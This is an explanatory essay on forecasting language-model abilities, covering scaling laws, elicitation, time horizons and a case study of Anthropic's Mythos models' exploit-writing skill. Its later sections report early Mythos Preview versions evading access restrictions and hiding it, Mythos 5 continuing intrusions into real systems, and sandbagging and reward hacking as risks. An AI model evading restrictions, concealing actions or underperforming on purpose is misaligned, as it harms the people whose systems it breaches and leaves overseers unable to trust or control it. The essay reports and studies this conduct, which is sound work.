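The loss is an average over a great many tokens, which smooths out luck and small jumps. A test score depends on far fewer tokens and often on an all-or-nothing cutoff, and this cutoff is the main point of the mirage argument. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a further difficulty with multiple-choice tests to the probability that models give to wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%,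 while a larger model gives them 10% and 12%. The larger model is five times as likely to produce the right answer, but it fails a question that the smaller one passed. A researcher who wants to forecast the score therefore has to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options as well.

Averaging over many tests makes performance easier to forecast. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, forecast the average error on 17 tests for models trained with more than 20 times as much compute as the models used to fit the forecast. Fitting this forecast required models trained with more compute than those needed to forecast the loss.

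In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined the same project's 46 tests one at a time. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend. An average over tests can still be steady because irregularities in different tests partly cancel. A steady average may be enough for choosing between two designs, but assessing the risk from one dangerous ability requires a forecast for that ability.

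The 39% figure applies only to one collection of tests and models. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' data but followed a clean curve in another project, which used more answer choices per question. Lourie, Hu and Cho also accept that better methods might make more tests predictable.

Even the choice of validation data, the separate text on which researchers measure the loss, can reverse a trend. Gadre and colleagues trained models on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared these models on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When they plotted the scores against the loss on C4 text, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner. When they used the loss on computer code instead, the C4 models did. This is likely because RedPajama contains much more code. A model trained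 on it can predict code well while being weak at conversation, so a C4 model with the same loss on code is probably stronger overall.

A single average loss may also discard information that would help a forecaster. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast language models' test scores. For each model, the network receives the scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tests was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped formula, even though the researchers had given the formula the true later loss. The network's estimates of its own uncertainty were also fairly good, since ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%. But the method extends a training run that has already begun, so a developer cannot use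 it to decide whether to start one.

### Equal loss and similar abilities

Loss and performance are related more regularly among models trained on the same data. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that the pretraining data largely determined how loss related to performance on other text and tests. Model size, how text was split into tokens, and even large differences in network design generally had little effect. Models with equal loss on the same data should therefore have similar abilities, and Du and colleagues also found this when they compared three model sizes.

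Lourie and colleagues (2026) relied on this pattern and checked it on several easy tests. They compared two versions of the transformer that place one component differently, and the scores of both fell along the same line when plotted against loss. A developer who is improving a network's design can therefore use the loss as a guide without testing every ability. But the pattern implies only that models with the same loss will have similar abilities. If no model trained on a given dataset has reached a loss of 1.9, nobody has seen which abilities come with that loss.

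The pattern also has exceptions. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, cite a 2023 study in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on tests. They also ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on hard tests of mathematics, science and programming. The models' loss on web text predicted this ranking poorly, with a correlation of 0.36. The 18 models differed in both pretraining data and post-training, so this result does not contradict Mayilvahanan and colleagues. Developers usually change both between commercial models too, which makes equal loss a weaker guide when comparing those models.

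Patel and colleagues got better results by giving each model expert solutions to the problems and measuring how well it predicted the steps. A combination of these measurements had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking on tests that the researchers had not used to choose the combination. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict many steps of the solution, and a final score of zero does not reflect this ability.

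### Abilities that small models lack

When every available model scores near chance, the graph of scores is flat and a forecaster has no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, deal with this by fine-tuning weak models on the task. They describe a test score as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's pretraining loss and B is the score of a model without the ability. E is the loss at which scores begin to rise, and A is how fast they rise after that. Fine-tuning raises E, which means that weaker models start to succeed, and more fine-tuning examples raise it further. Snell and colleagues fit this shift with a second formula, in which n is the number of examples and k, α and c are fitted numbers:

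E(n) = k × (ln n)^α + c

For example, suppose α is 1, models fine-tuned on 5,000 examples start to succeed at a loss of 2.20, and models fine-tuned on 500 start at 2.10. Each tenfold cut in the number of examples then lowers the starting loss by 0.10. Putting five solved examples in the prompt is like two more tenfold cuts, so the forecast is that models without fine-tuning will start to succeed at a loss of 1.90.

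Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of openly available models. They used saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter model, all of which scored near chance on four tests, to forecast the loss at which larger models would begin to improve. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true value, and some were much closer. An error of 0.1 can still matter, since in the earlier example that difference in loss separates runs of 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations.

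The researchers then left out their better models to see how early the method would still work. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, they could forecast the starting point from models that used 4.3 times less computing than the first model to pass it. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, but only 2.3 and 1.9 for two language tests. These factors are far smaller than the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's coding forecast. A developer who planned to use ten times as much computing for the next model might get no warning of a new ability.

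Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they could not check. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. They forecast that models trained on the same data would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test easier instead of changing the model. They use three kinds of hint:

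- Truncation puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt.
- Masking puts the whole solution in the prompt but hides some of the words.
- Logit mixing has a stronger model, called the teacher, help to choose each token.

They found that accuracy rises smoothly as the hints get stronger, even for models that score near zero without help. Stronger hints also have much the same effect as more computing, so one formula can cover both:

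accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁S + β₂H + β₃)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

S is the model's scale, here the base-10 logarithm of its computing operations, and H is the strength of the hint. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the formula rescales it to run from B to A. F is a minimum score, which keeps the forecast flat until a model is strong enough to do better. β₁ and β₂ measure how much scale and hints help, and β₃ moves the curve left or right.

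Suppose A is 1, B is 0, F is 2%, β₁ is 1.5, β₂ is 5 and β₃ is −35.5. The formula then gives these scores:

| Computing operations | No hint | H = 0.3 | H = 0.6 | H = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2% | 2% | 8% | 27% |
| 10²¹ | 2% | 8% | 27% | 62% |
| 10²² | 8% | 27% | 62% | 88% |
| 10²³ | 27% | 62% | 88% | 97% |

A tenfold increase in computing adds 1.5 to the sum inside σ, and so does raising the hint by 0.3, because 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. A developer who had trained only the first two models would measure 2% for both without hints, but could learn from the hinted scores that raising the hint by 0.3 has the same effect as a tenfold increase in computing. The largest model without a hint should therefore match the smallest model with a hint of 0.9, at 27%.

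Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on Delphi, a set of openly available models trained in the same way at different sizes. With hints, they used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³ operations to within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same models without hints missed by 13 points. Across Delphi and four other model families, on three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

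The standard curve is a weak baseline. In one case it forecast almost 100% for a model that scored 12%, because two scores near zero barely limit how steeply the curve can rise. The forecasts were also for models that already existed, and the researchers chose the formula's shape after plotting results from models of all sizes. OpenAI recorded its forecasts in advance, which made them a stricter test in this respect.

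Reaching an average error of 3.3 points also required a teacher, an openly available Llama model with the full solution in its prompt, and results averaged over repeated training runs. When van Adrichem and colleagues used only one random seed at most sizes, the average error of their Delphi forecasts rose to 10.2 points. Developers who use the method therefore need extra runs, though small runs take little compute compared with the model they want to forecast.

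### Forecasts over time

Scaling laws usually assume that training methods will stay the same, but people who forecast the state of the art also have to guess how methods will improve. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, arranged a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted the best scores on four tests by June 2022. They expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but the best result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best result was 67.5%. Progress on recognising images altered to fool the model, however, was slower than they expected.

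The record on MATH came from Minerva, a language model that Google had trained further on mathematical text. The forecasters were therefore wrong partly because they misjudged what developers would choose to work on, which they could not have predicted by comparing models of different sizes.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested how quickly forecasts based on pretraining compute go out of date. They collected scores for thousands of openly available post-trained models. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated a bound that 98% of models should score below. They fitted these bounds to models from one period, usually three months, and checked them against models from the next.

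On four of six tests, covering knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the share of later models below the bound stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On hard mathematics problems, later models exceeded the bound more often than expected, and the bound kept rising. The bound for an instruction-following test also drifted somewhat. Zhang and colleagues found that base models were already close to the bound on a knowledge test but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. It makes sense that bounds based on pretraining would become outdated sooner on tests where post-training helps most.

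Even the stable results are a fairly easy test of forecasting, because the gap between periods was short and the researchers checked only amounts of computing that the earlier models had also covered. An error of two percentage points can also matter. If 96% of models fall below the bound instead of the expected 98%, twice as many exceed it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares models of very different ability by their time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR records how long skilled people take to complete each task in a set, then estimates how a model's chance of success falls as that time increases. A model that completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks has a time horizon of one hour.

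METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time for models' time horizons of seven months since 2019, possibly shortening to four months in 2024. When METR published its first estimates in March 2025, the leading models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. Over the 20 months to November 2026, the seven-month trend would have raised the horizon to about 6 hours and the four-month trend to about 27 hours.

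These two forecasts differ more than fourfold, and in March 2025 nobody could be sure which trend would continue. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update shows some capabilities still improving exponentially. The update also adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, so old forecasts are harder to compare with new estimates.

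Estimates of the horizon itself are rough. METR (2026) explains in a January revision that it timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of four months, such an error would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about five months. METR may also have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a bias that might affect the doubling time and that the analysis could not rule out.

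Time horizons also give little evidence of how well models do work without checkable answers. Newsroom America reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon of ten hours would not mean that a model can do every job that takes a person ten hours, or show which tasks the model will fail.

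### Every forecast needs a test

Each of these methods starts from something that a person has already decided to measure, and most need further material as well:

| Method | What forecasters need first | How far ahead researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's coding forecast | Problems that smaller models sometimes solve | 1,000 times the computing |
| Fine-tuning weak models | A test and training examples for the task | About 2 to 4 times the computing |
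| Hinted scaling laws | A test with worked solutions, and sometimes a stronger model | 1,000 times the computing in the main Delphi result |
| Bounds on scores | A test and results from many earlier models | The next few months, with no increase in computing |
| Time horizons | Tasks with known or estimated human times | No single forecast to check, since the two trends differ more than fourfold after 20 months |

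Hu and colleagues' network comes closest to avoiding this requirement, because it can forecast scores on tests that were absent from its training. But it still needs the language model's early scores on the new test. A scaling law for the loss is fitted without tests of particular abilities, so it doesn't forecast those abilities.

Such forecasts can miss behaviours that nobody has thought to test for, such as emergent misalignment. Before Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, even a perfect forecast of its loss and programming scores would not have shown whether it would recommend enslaving humanity. Most of these methods also forecast capabilities, and a model's propensities may not follow the same curves. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that hints could help developers control behaviours such as reward hacking, but they have not tested this.

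A developer can forecast more abilities by testing for more of them, but the forecasts will not include an ability that nobody has thought to test. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect that as models improve, it will become harder to write tests that have checked, readable solutions and that the best models do not already pass.

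## Abilities found in released models

Many of the best-known claims about emergence began when someone tried out a finished model and was surprised by what it could do. Such a report can show that a model has an ability, but it is weaker evidence about where the ability came from or whether anyone could have predicted it. These reports are also a biased sample, because people write about surprises and seldom about abilities that appeared when expected or that they looked for and did not find.

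### Sentiment and French

In 2017, three OpenAI researchers, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever, described an early case in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a network solely to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, then used its activations to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A cutoff on the value of just one of its 4,096 units gave 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all the units together. When the researchers held that unit at a high value, the network generated favourable reviews, and when they held it at a low value, it generated hostile ones.

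The network trained on reviews that nobody had labelled as positive or negative, so in that respect the ability was untargeted. But the researchers had chosen text full of opinions, and knowing whether a customer likes a product helps to predict what the customer will write next. They were surprised mainly that the network had gathered so much of this information in a single unit, the "sentiment neuron". This was less remarkable than it looked, because Donnelly and Roegiest found in 2019 that a classifier did about as well without that unit. A hundred randomly chosen units could do better than the sentiment neuron alone.

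GPT-2's French is a clearer example of an untargeted ability, because its developers had tried to remove non-English pages from the training data. They prompted the model with several pairs in the form "English sentence = French sentence", followed by an unfinished pair. On a standard test, GPT-2 scored 11.5 BLEU from French into English, while the best system trained without example translations scored 33.5. From English into French it scored 5, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically compiled dictionary. The difference between the two directions makes sense, because GPT-2 was trained on about 4,000 times as much English as French and could write fluent English from the gist of a French sentence.

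Radford and colleagues also published some translations that had survived their filter, mostly in English articles that quoted a French phrase and explained it. GPT-2's training data therefore contained a little French and a few demonstrations of translation.

### Better arithmetic without more training

Some abilities go unnoticed because nobody has prompted the model in the right way. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI was already selling. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, it got 17.7% right. When they started its answer with "Let's think step by step", it got 78.7% right. The same phrase raised its score on the harder GSM8K problems from 10.4% to 40.7%. The wording mattered, since starting with "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5% on MultiArith.

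A model that answers immediately must do all its work before it writes the first token of the answer. If it writes out the steps, it can use each result in the next step. To find how many rolls a baker has left after making 4 trays of 12 and selling 29, the model can write "4 × 12 = 48" and then only has to subtract 29 from 48. Jason Wei and colleagues had shown a similar effect earlier that year by putting worked solutions in the prompt, which raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 17.9% to 56.9%. They found that the technique helped large models much more than small ones, which tended to write fluent but illogical steps.

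The parameters did not change in either experiment, so neither training nor scale can explain the improvement. A graph of the best known score over time would still show a jump in 2022. It is harder to say whether OpenAI targeted the ability, because it did not publish the training data and the web contains many worked solutions. In 2022, step-by-step arithmetic may have been a by-product of training, but companies now reward it directly.

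### The Bengali claim

In April 2023, the American television programme *60 Minutes* reported that a Google AI program had adapted on its own to Bengali, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a Google executive, said on the programme that the model could translate all of Bengali after very little prompting in the language.

Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, cited the company's published description of PaLM, which showed that Bengali made up 0.026% of the training data. PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens, so that share comes to about 200 million tokens, or some 2,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. A Google spokesperson then defended a narrower claim, that although PaLM had trained on Bengali text, nobody had trained it to translate between languages.

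That claim also needs qualifying, because Briakou and colleagues later found thousands of Bengali translations in PaLM's training data. Google may well not have set out to teach PaLM to translate Bengali, but PaLM's ability to do so is far less remarkable than picking up a language it had never seen would be.

Mitchell could check the claim quickly because Google had published a breakdown of the data by language. Finding the translations took a dedicated search by researchers with access to the text itself. A person needs to know what was in the pretraining data, the fine-tuning examples and the graded tasks to say that a model was "not trained for" something. For most current commercial models, only the developer has access to that information and may not have examined it.

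### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced the language model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these capabilities, which they called a consequence of general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

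Finding a flaw is different from writing an exploit, a program that makes use of the flaw. When tested on an old version of the Firefox web browser, Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control of the browser another 29 times.

In this test, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, researchers gave the model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and made five attempts with each, or 250 in all. Almost all of the 181 successes relied on the same two flaws. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed the flaws in the next version. The test also left out some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox, which isolates a web page from the rest of the computer.

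Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models when the researchers removed the two flaws. Across both versions of the test, it used four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and did so unreliably. In another test, Anthropic grades the worst crash a model can cause in widely used open-source programs from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5, complete control, on ten programs.

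A model that does well on a known flaw may have memorised a published solution, and Carlini and colleagues saw signs of this in a few cases. But Mythos Preview also found flaws that it cannot have memorised, because nobody had reported them, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years.

### How sudden was the jump?

The rise from 2 exploits to 181 comes from just two models. Anthropic has not disclosed their sizes, so nobody outside the company can plot the result against scale. The score is also all-or-nothing, like the ones in the debate about whether emergent abilities are a mirage. Results for later models on the same test show how much this matters:

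| Model | Working exploits in 250 attempts | Partial control or better |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 172 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 131 | 218 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 181 | 210 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 221 | 225 |

According to figures in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model from July, Opus 5 made about six times as many working exploits as Opus 4.8 but gained at least partial control only about 27% more often. Opus 4.8 usually gained partial control but seldom produced a working exploit. Opus 4.6 may also have been closer to success than its two exploits suggested, although the comparison between later models does not prove it. For someone defending a browser, the number of working exploits still matters more than the number of partial successes.

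The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about fifteen security tests into one index. Most of the tests measure how well a model can develop exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

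Seven months ahead means that someone extending the trend would have expected a model this good around November 2026 instead of April. They would have correctly predicted the ability but not its timing, and the interval is wide enough that the error could be modest or serious. The index also has to combine tests of different difficulty. Several of the older tests were too easy to distinguish the best models, which partly explains why some people at first saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

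Another reason for the confusion was that people had tested two versions of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that a version from earlier in its training was very close to GPT-5.5, while the one Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. Both came from the same model, so size presumably does not explain the gap. Later training, whatever it consisted of, seems to have contributed a lot.

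Models' abilities on cyber tasks also grew faster than forecast. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that these abilities were doubling every eight months. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, the institute later revised this to 4.7 months, and both Mythos and GPT-5.5 exceeded the faster trend.

### Finding flaws and using them

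The evidence of a jump is much weaker for finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations disclosed after Anthropic gave a group of companies access to the model. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the programme included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and the organisations might also have found many more flaws by spending much more on an older model.

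Earlier systems were already good at finding security flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to show what Mythos Preview could do. Recognising a flaw is easier than searching a large program for one, so this evidence is limited. Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was a harder test because its developers had already scanned the code with several AI tools. Of the five problems Mythos Preview reported, one was a minor flaw and four were false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had.

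Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in this area probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. Its skill at writing exploits helps, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. A headline about a leap in "cyber capabilities" therefore combines one ability that clearly improved ahead of trend with another that may not have.

### What "explicitly" leaves open

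The statement that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these abilities is compatible with several kinds of training. The company might have used no security tasks. It might have trained the model to repair security flaws but not to exploit them. Or some of the graded programming tasks might have unintentionally rewarded breaking into a program.

Anthropic describes the training data only in general terms, as a mixture of public web pages, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, followed by "substantial post-training". The data almost certainly included material about exploits, since the web contains plenty of writing on computer security. Training a model to write and repair programs also builds much of the skill needed to attack them, because fixing a security flaw properly requires understanding what input would trigger it and what would happen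 next. Carlini and colleagues note that the same improvements made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them.

Some readers dropped the qualification. A newsletter article, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, said that Anthropic "didn’t train" the model on security-related tasks. This claim is stronger than Anthropic's and, much as with Bengali, turns a statement about the developers' aims into one about the data.

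Beren Millidge doubts the original statement in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) and suspects that Anthropic rewarded the model directly for success at security tasks. Millidge argues that a steep rise in one skill usually comes from reinforcement learning on that skill, while a larger pretraining run tends to improve everything modestly. Mythos Preview's scores improved most on security, substantially on programming and less elsewhere. Security tasks also suit reinforcement learning well, because a program can check whether an attack worked, which is far easier than devising one.

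Millidge had no inside information and calls the argument speculative. The pattern of scores fits the theory, but it would also fit a model that had become good enough at programming to complete a chain of steps when earlier models had failed at one. *Is Mythos good at cyber because it kept hacking Anthropic's sandboxes?* suggests instead, with about 70% confidence, that training accidentally rewarded related behaviour. Several commenters disputed this.

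Opus 5 provides better evidence than any of these arguments. Anthropic writes in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that, as with Opus 4.8, it "intentionally avoided" training the model on cyber tasks. This is firmer language than it used for Mythos Preview. Opus 5 still produced 131 working exploits in the Firefox test. If Anthropic's description is accurate, general training can produce a great deal of this ability without anyone targeting it.

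Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, suggests that general training may not produce all of a model's skill at exploiting software. In a later version of Anthropic's open-source test, Opus 5 caused at least a basic crash in 79.4% of the programs' entry points and Mythos 5 in 80%, but Opus 5 gained complete control in only 4 cases, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Targeted training might explain the difference, but Mythos 5 might also be a larger or otherwise stronger model. Opus 5 could also have picked up some of the skill indirectly, because its training data included text generated by other models, which Anthropic does not name. To separate these causes, Anthropic would have to train the same model with and without security tasks and publish the results.

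By then, Anthropic had also "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" these capabilities while training Claude Opus 4.7, its first release after Mythos Preview, according to a company statement quoted by ITPro. From that point, Anthropic at least foresaw that training models to program better would also make them better at exploiting flaws, even when it did not want them to have that skill.

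It is harder to judge whether Anthropic foresaw the ability in Mythos Preview itself. It had some general warning, since early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable. Anthropic also combined hundreds of tests into an index and found that its models' overall progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where it divided the earlier period from the later one. It attributes the gains it can identify to advances by its human researchers that it has not made public, so an outsider extending the old trend could not have allowed for them.

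### Why a failed test proves little

A test of a finished model sets only a lower bound on its abilities, because the model may fail through bad luck or incomplete elicitation.

The part played by luck is easy to calculate. Suppose a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%. A tester who sees 300 failures can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1%, but cannot conclude that it is zero. For large n, the highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is close to 3/n:

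| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even a low success rate matters when attempts are cheap. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000, and the run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50. If one run in a thousand finds such a flaw, a tester who stops after 300 runs has a 74% chance of missing it, and someone with a larger budget could continue the search.

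More attempts do not help if they all share the same weakness. Researchers could have given GPT-3 the same arithmetic problems thousands of times with an ordinary prompt and concluded, with great statistical confidence, that it solved about 18% of them, without learning that it could solve 79% when it wrote out its steps. The formula measures the success rate for one set-up, but the tester usually wants to know the rate for the best set-up that anyone might find.

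A model's performance on a test can depend on how much computing it is allowed to use. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Performance was still improving at that limit, and the institute expects that a higher limit would produce better results.

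In the same round of tests, Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulation, which involved an industrial control system. The institute warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The caution was justified, as a later version of Mythos Preview finished the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. With only three attempts, the testers would have had about a one in three chance of seeing that version fail every time.

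Models sometimes stop before they have to. On a test with 16 stages of progress towards an exploit, Opus 5 reached an average of 9.62. When the testing software prompted it to keep trying each time it stopped early, the average rose to 10.14. In the Firefox test, Sonnet 4.6 did better after the researchers removed the two most promising flaws. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that the model had correctly identified those two flaws but lacked the skill to exploit them, and that it had more success with the others once it was forced to consider them.

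A model's training can hide its abilities as well. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may fail a test because it won't attempt the task, so Anthropic runs many of its tests on a "helpful-only" version without that training. For its automated tests on biological weapons, the company reports the highest score that any version of the model achieved. A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic checks for this, but might not detect it if the model hides its ability skilfully enough.

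Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The Firefox test left out some of the browser's defences, and the institute's simulated networks had nobody watching for intruders. Success in such a test shows that the model can do at least that much against a weakly defended target, but not that it could break into a well-defended one.

### Testing before release

AI companies use these tests to decide who may use a model and with what safeguards. Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for catastrophic risks. One threshold is whether a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. The company tests several versions of a model during training, compares the final results with the thresholds, and publishes its conclusions when it releases the model.

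A developer can respond to a bad test result by restricting a release instead of cancelling it. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, to let them find and fix flaws before others had an equally capable model. Its policy had not required this, and it based the decision on the test results themselves rather than on a threshold set in advance. It released Opus 5 to the public after tests showed it was well behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits. Filters block requests for Opus 5 to write exploits but allow it to look for flaws in source code, which helps people writing software. The current model in the series, Claude Mythos 5.2, is again available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

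Testing before release may still come too late for some risks. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The company had first spent 24 hours checking for dangerous behaviour, which it had never done before internal use of a model. In the following weeks, early versions sometimes got around restrictions on their access, and in rare cases tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not know how risky these versions were when it gave them to its staff. Its automated tests did not reproduce the long working sessions in which most of this behaviour occurred.

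Tests also become less useful as models improve. Mythos Preview solved all 35 problems that Anthropic used from Cybench, a set of security challenges, on every attempt, so a test like this can no longer detect an improvement. To judge whether the model could automate AI research, Anthropic relied largely on its employees' experience of working with it. The company concluded that the model could not, but with less confidence than for any previous model. A few months later, when judging whether Mythos 5 could help experts make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic wrote that the answer was "much less clear" than before.

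Propensities are easier to miss than capabilities. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given them access. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 continued despite considerable evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution.

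Anthropic has since built such a test, a simulated copy of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Developers can now measure this propensity and try to reduce it, but they learned to test for it only after it had caused harm. Anthropic expects that its tests still have other gaps.

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biology, which concerns help with new kinds of weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. The case of Mythos Preview gives this doubt some support. A month before announcing that model, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This was true of Opus 4.6,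 but a defender who relied on it to plan for the next model would have been badly unprepared. Tests of Mythos Preview did reveal the change before the public could use the model, but by then Anthropic had already trained it and its own staff were using it.
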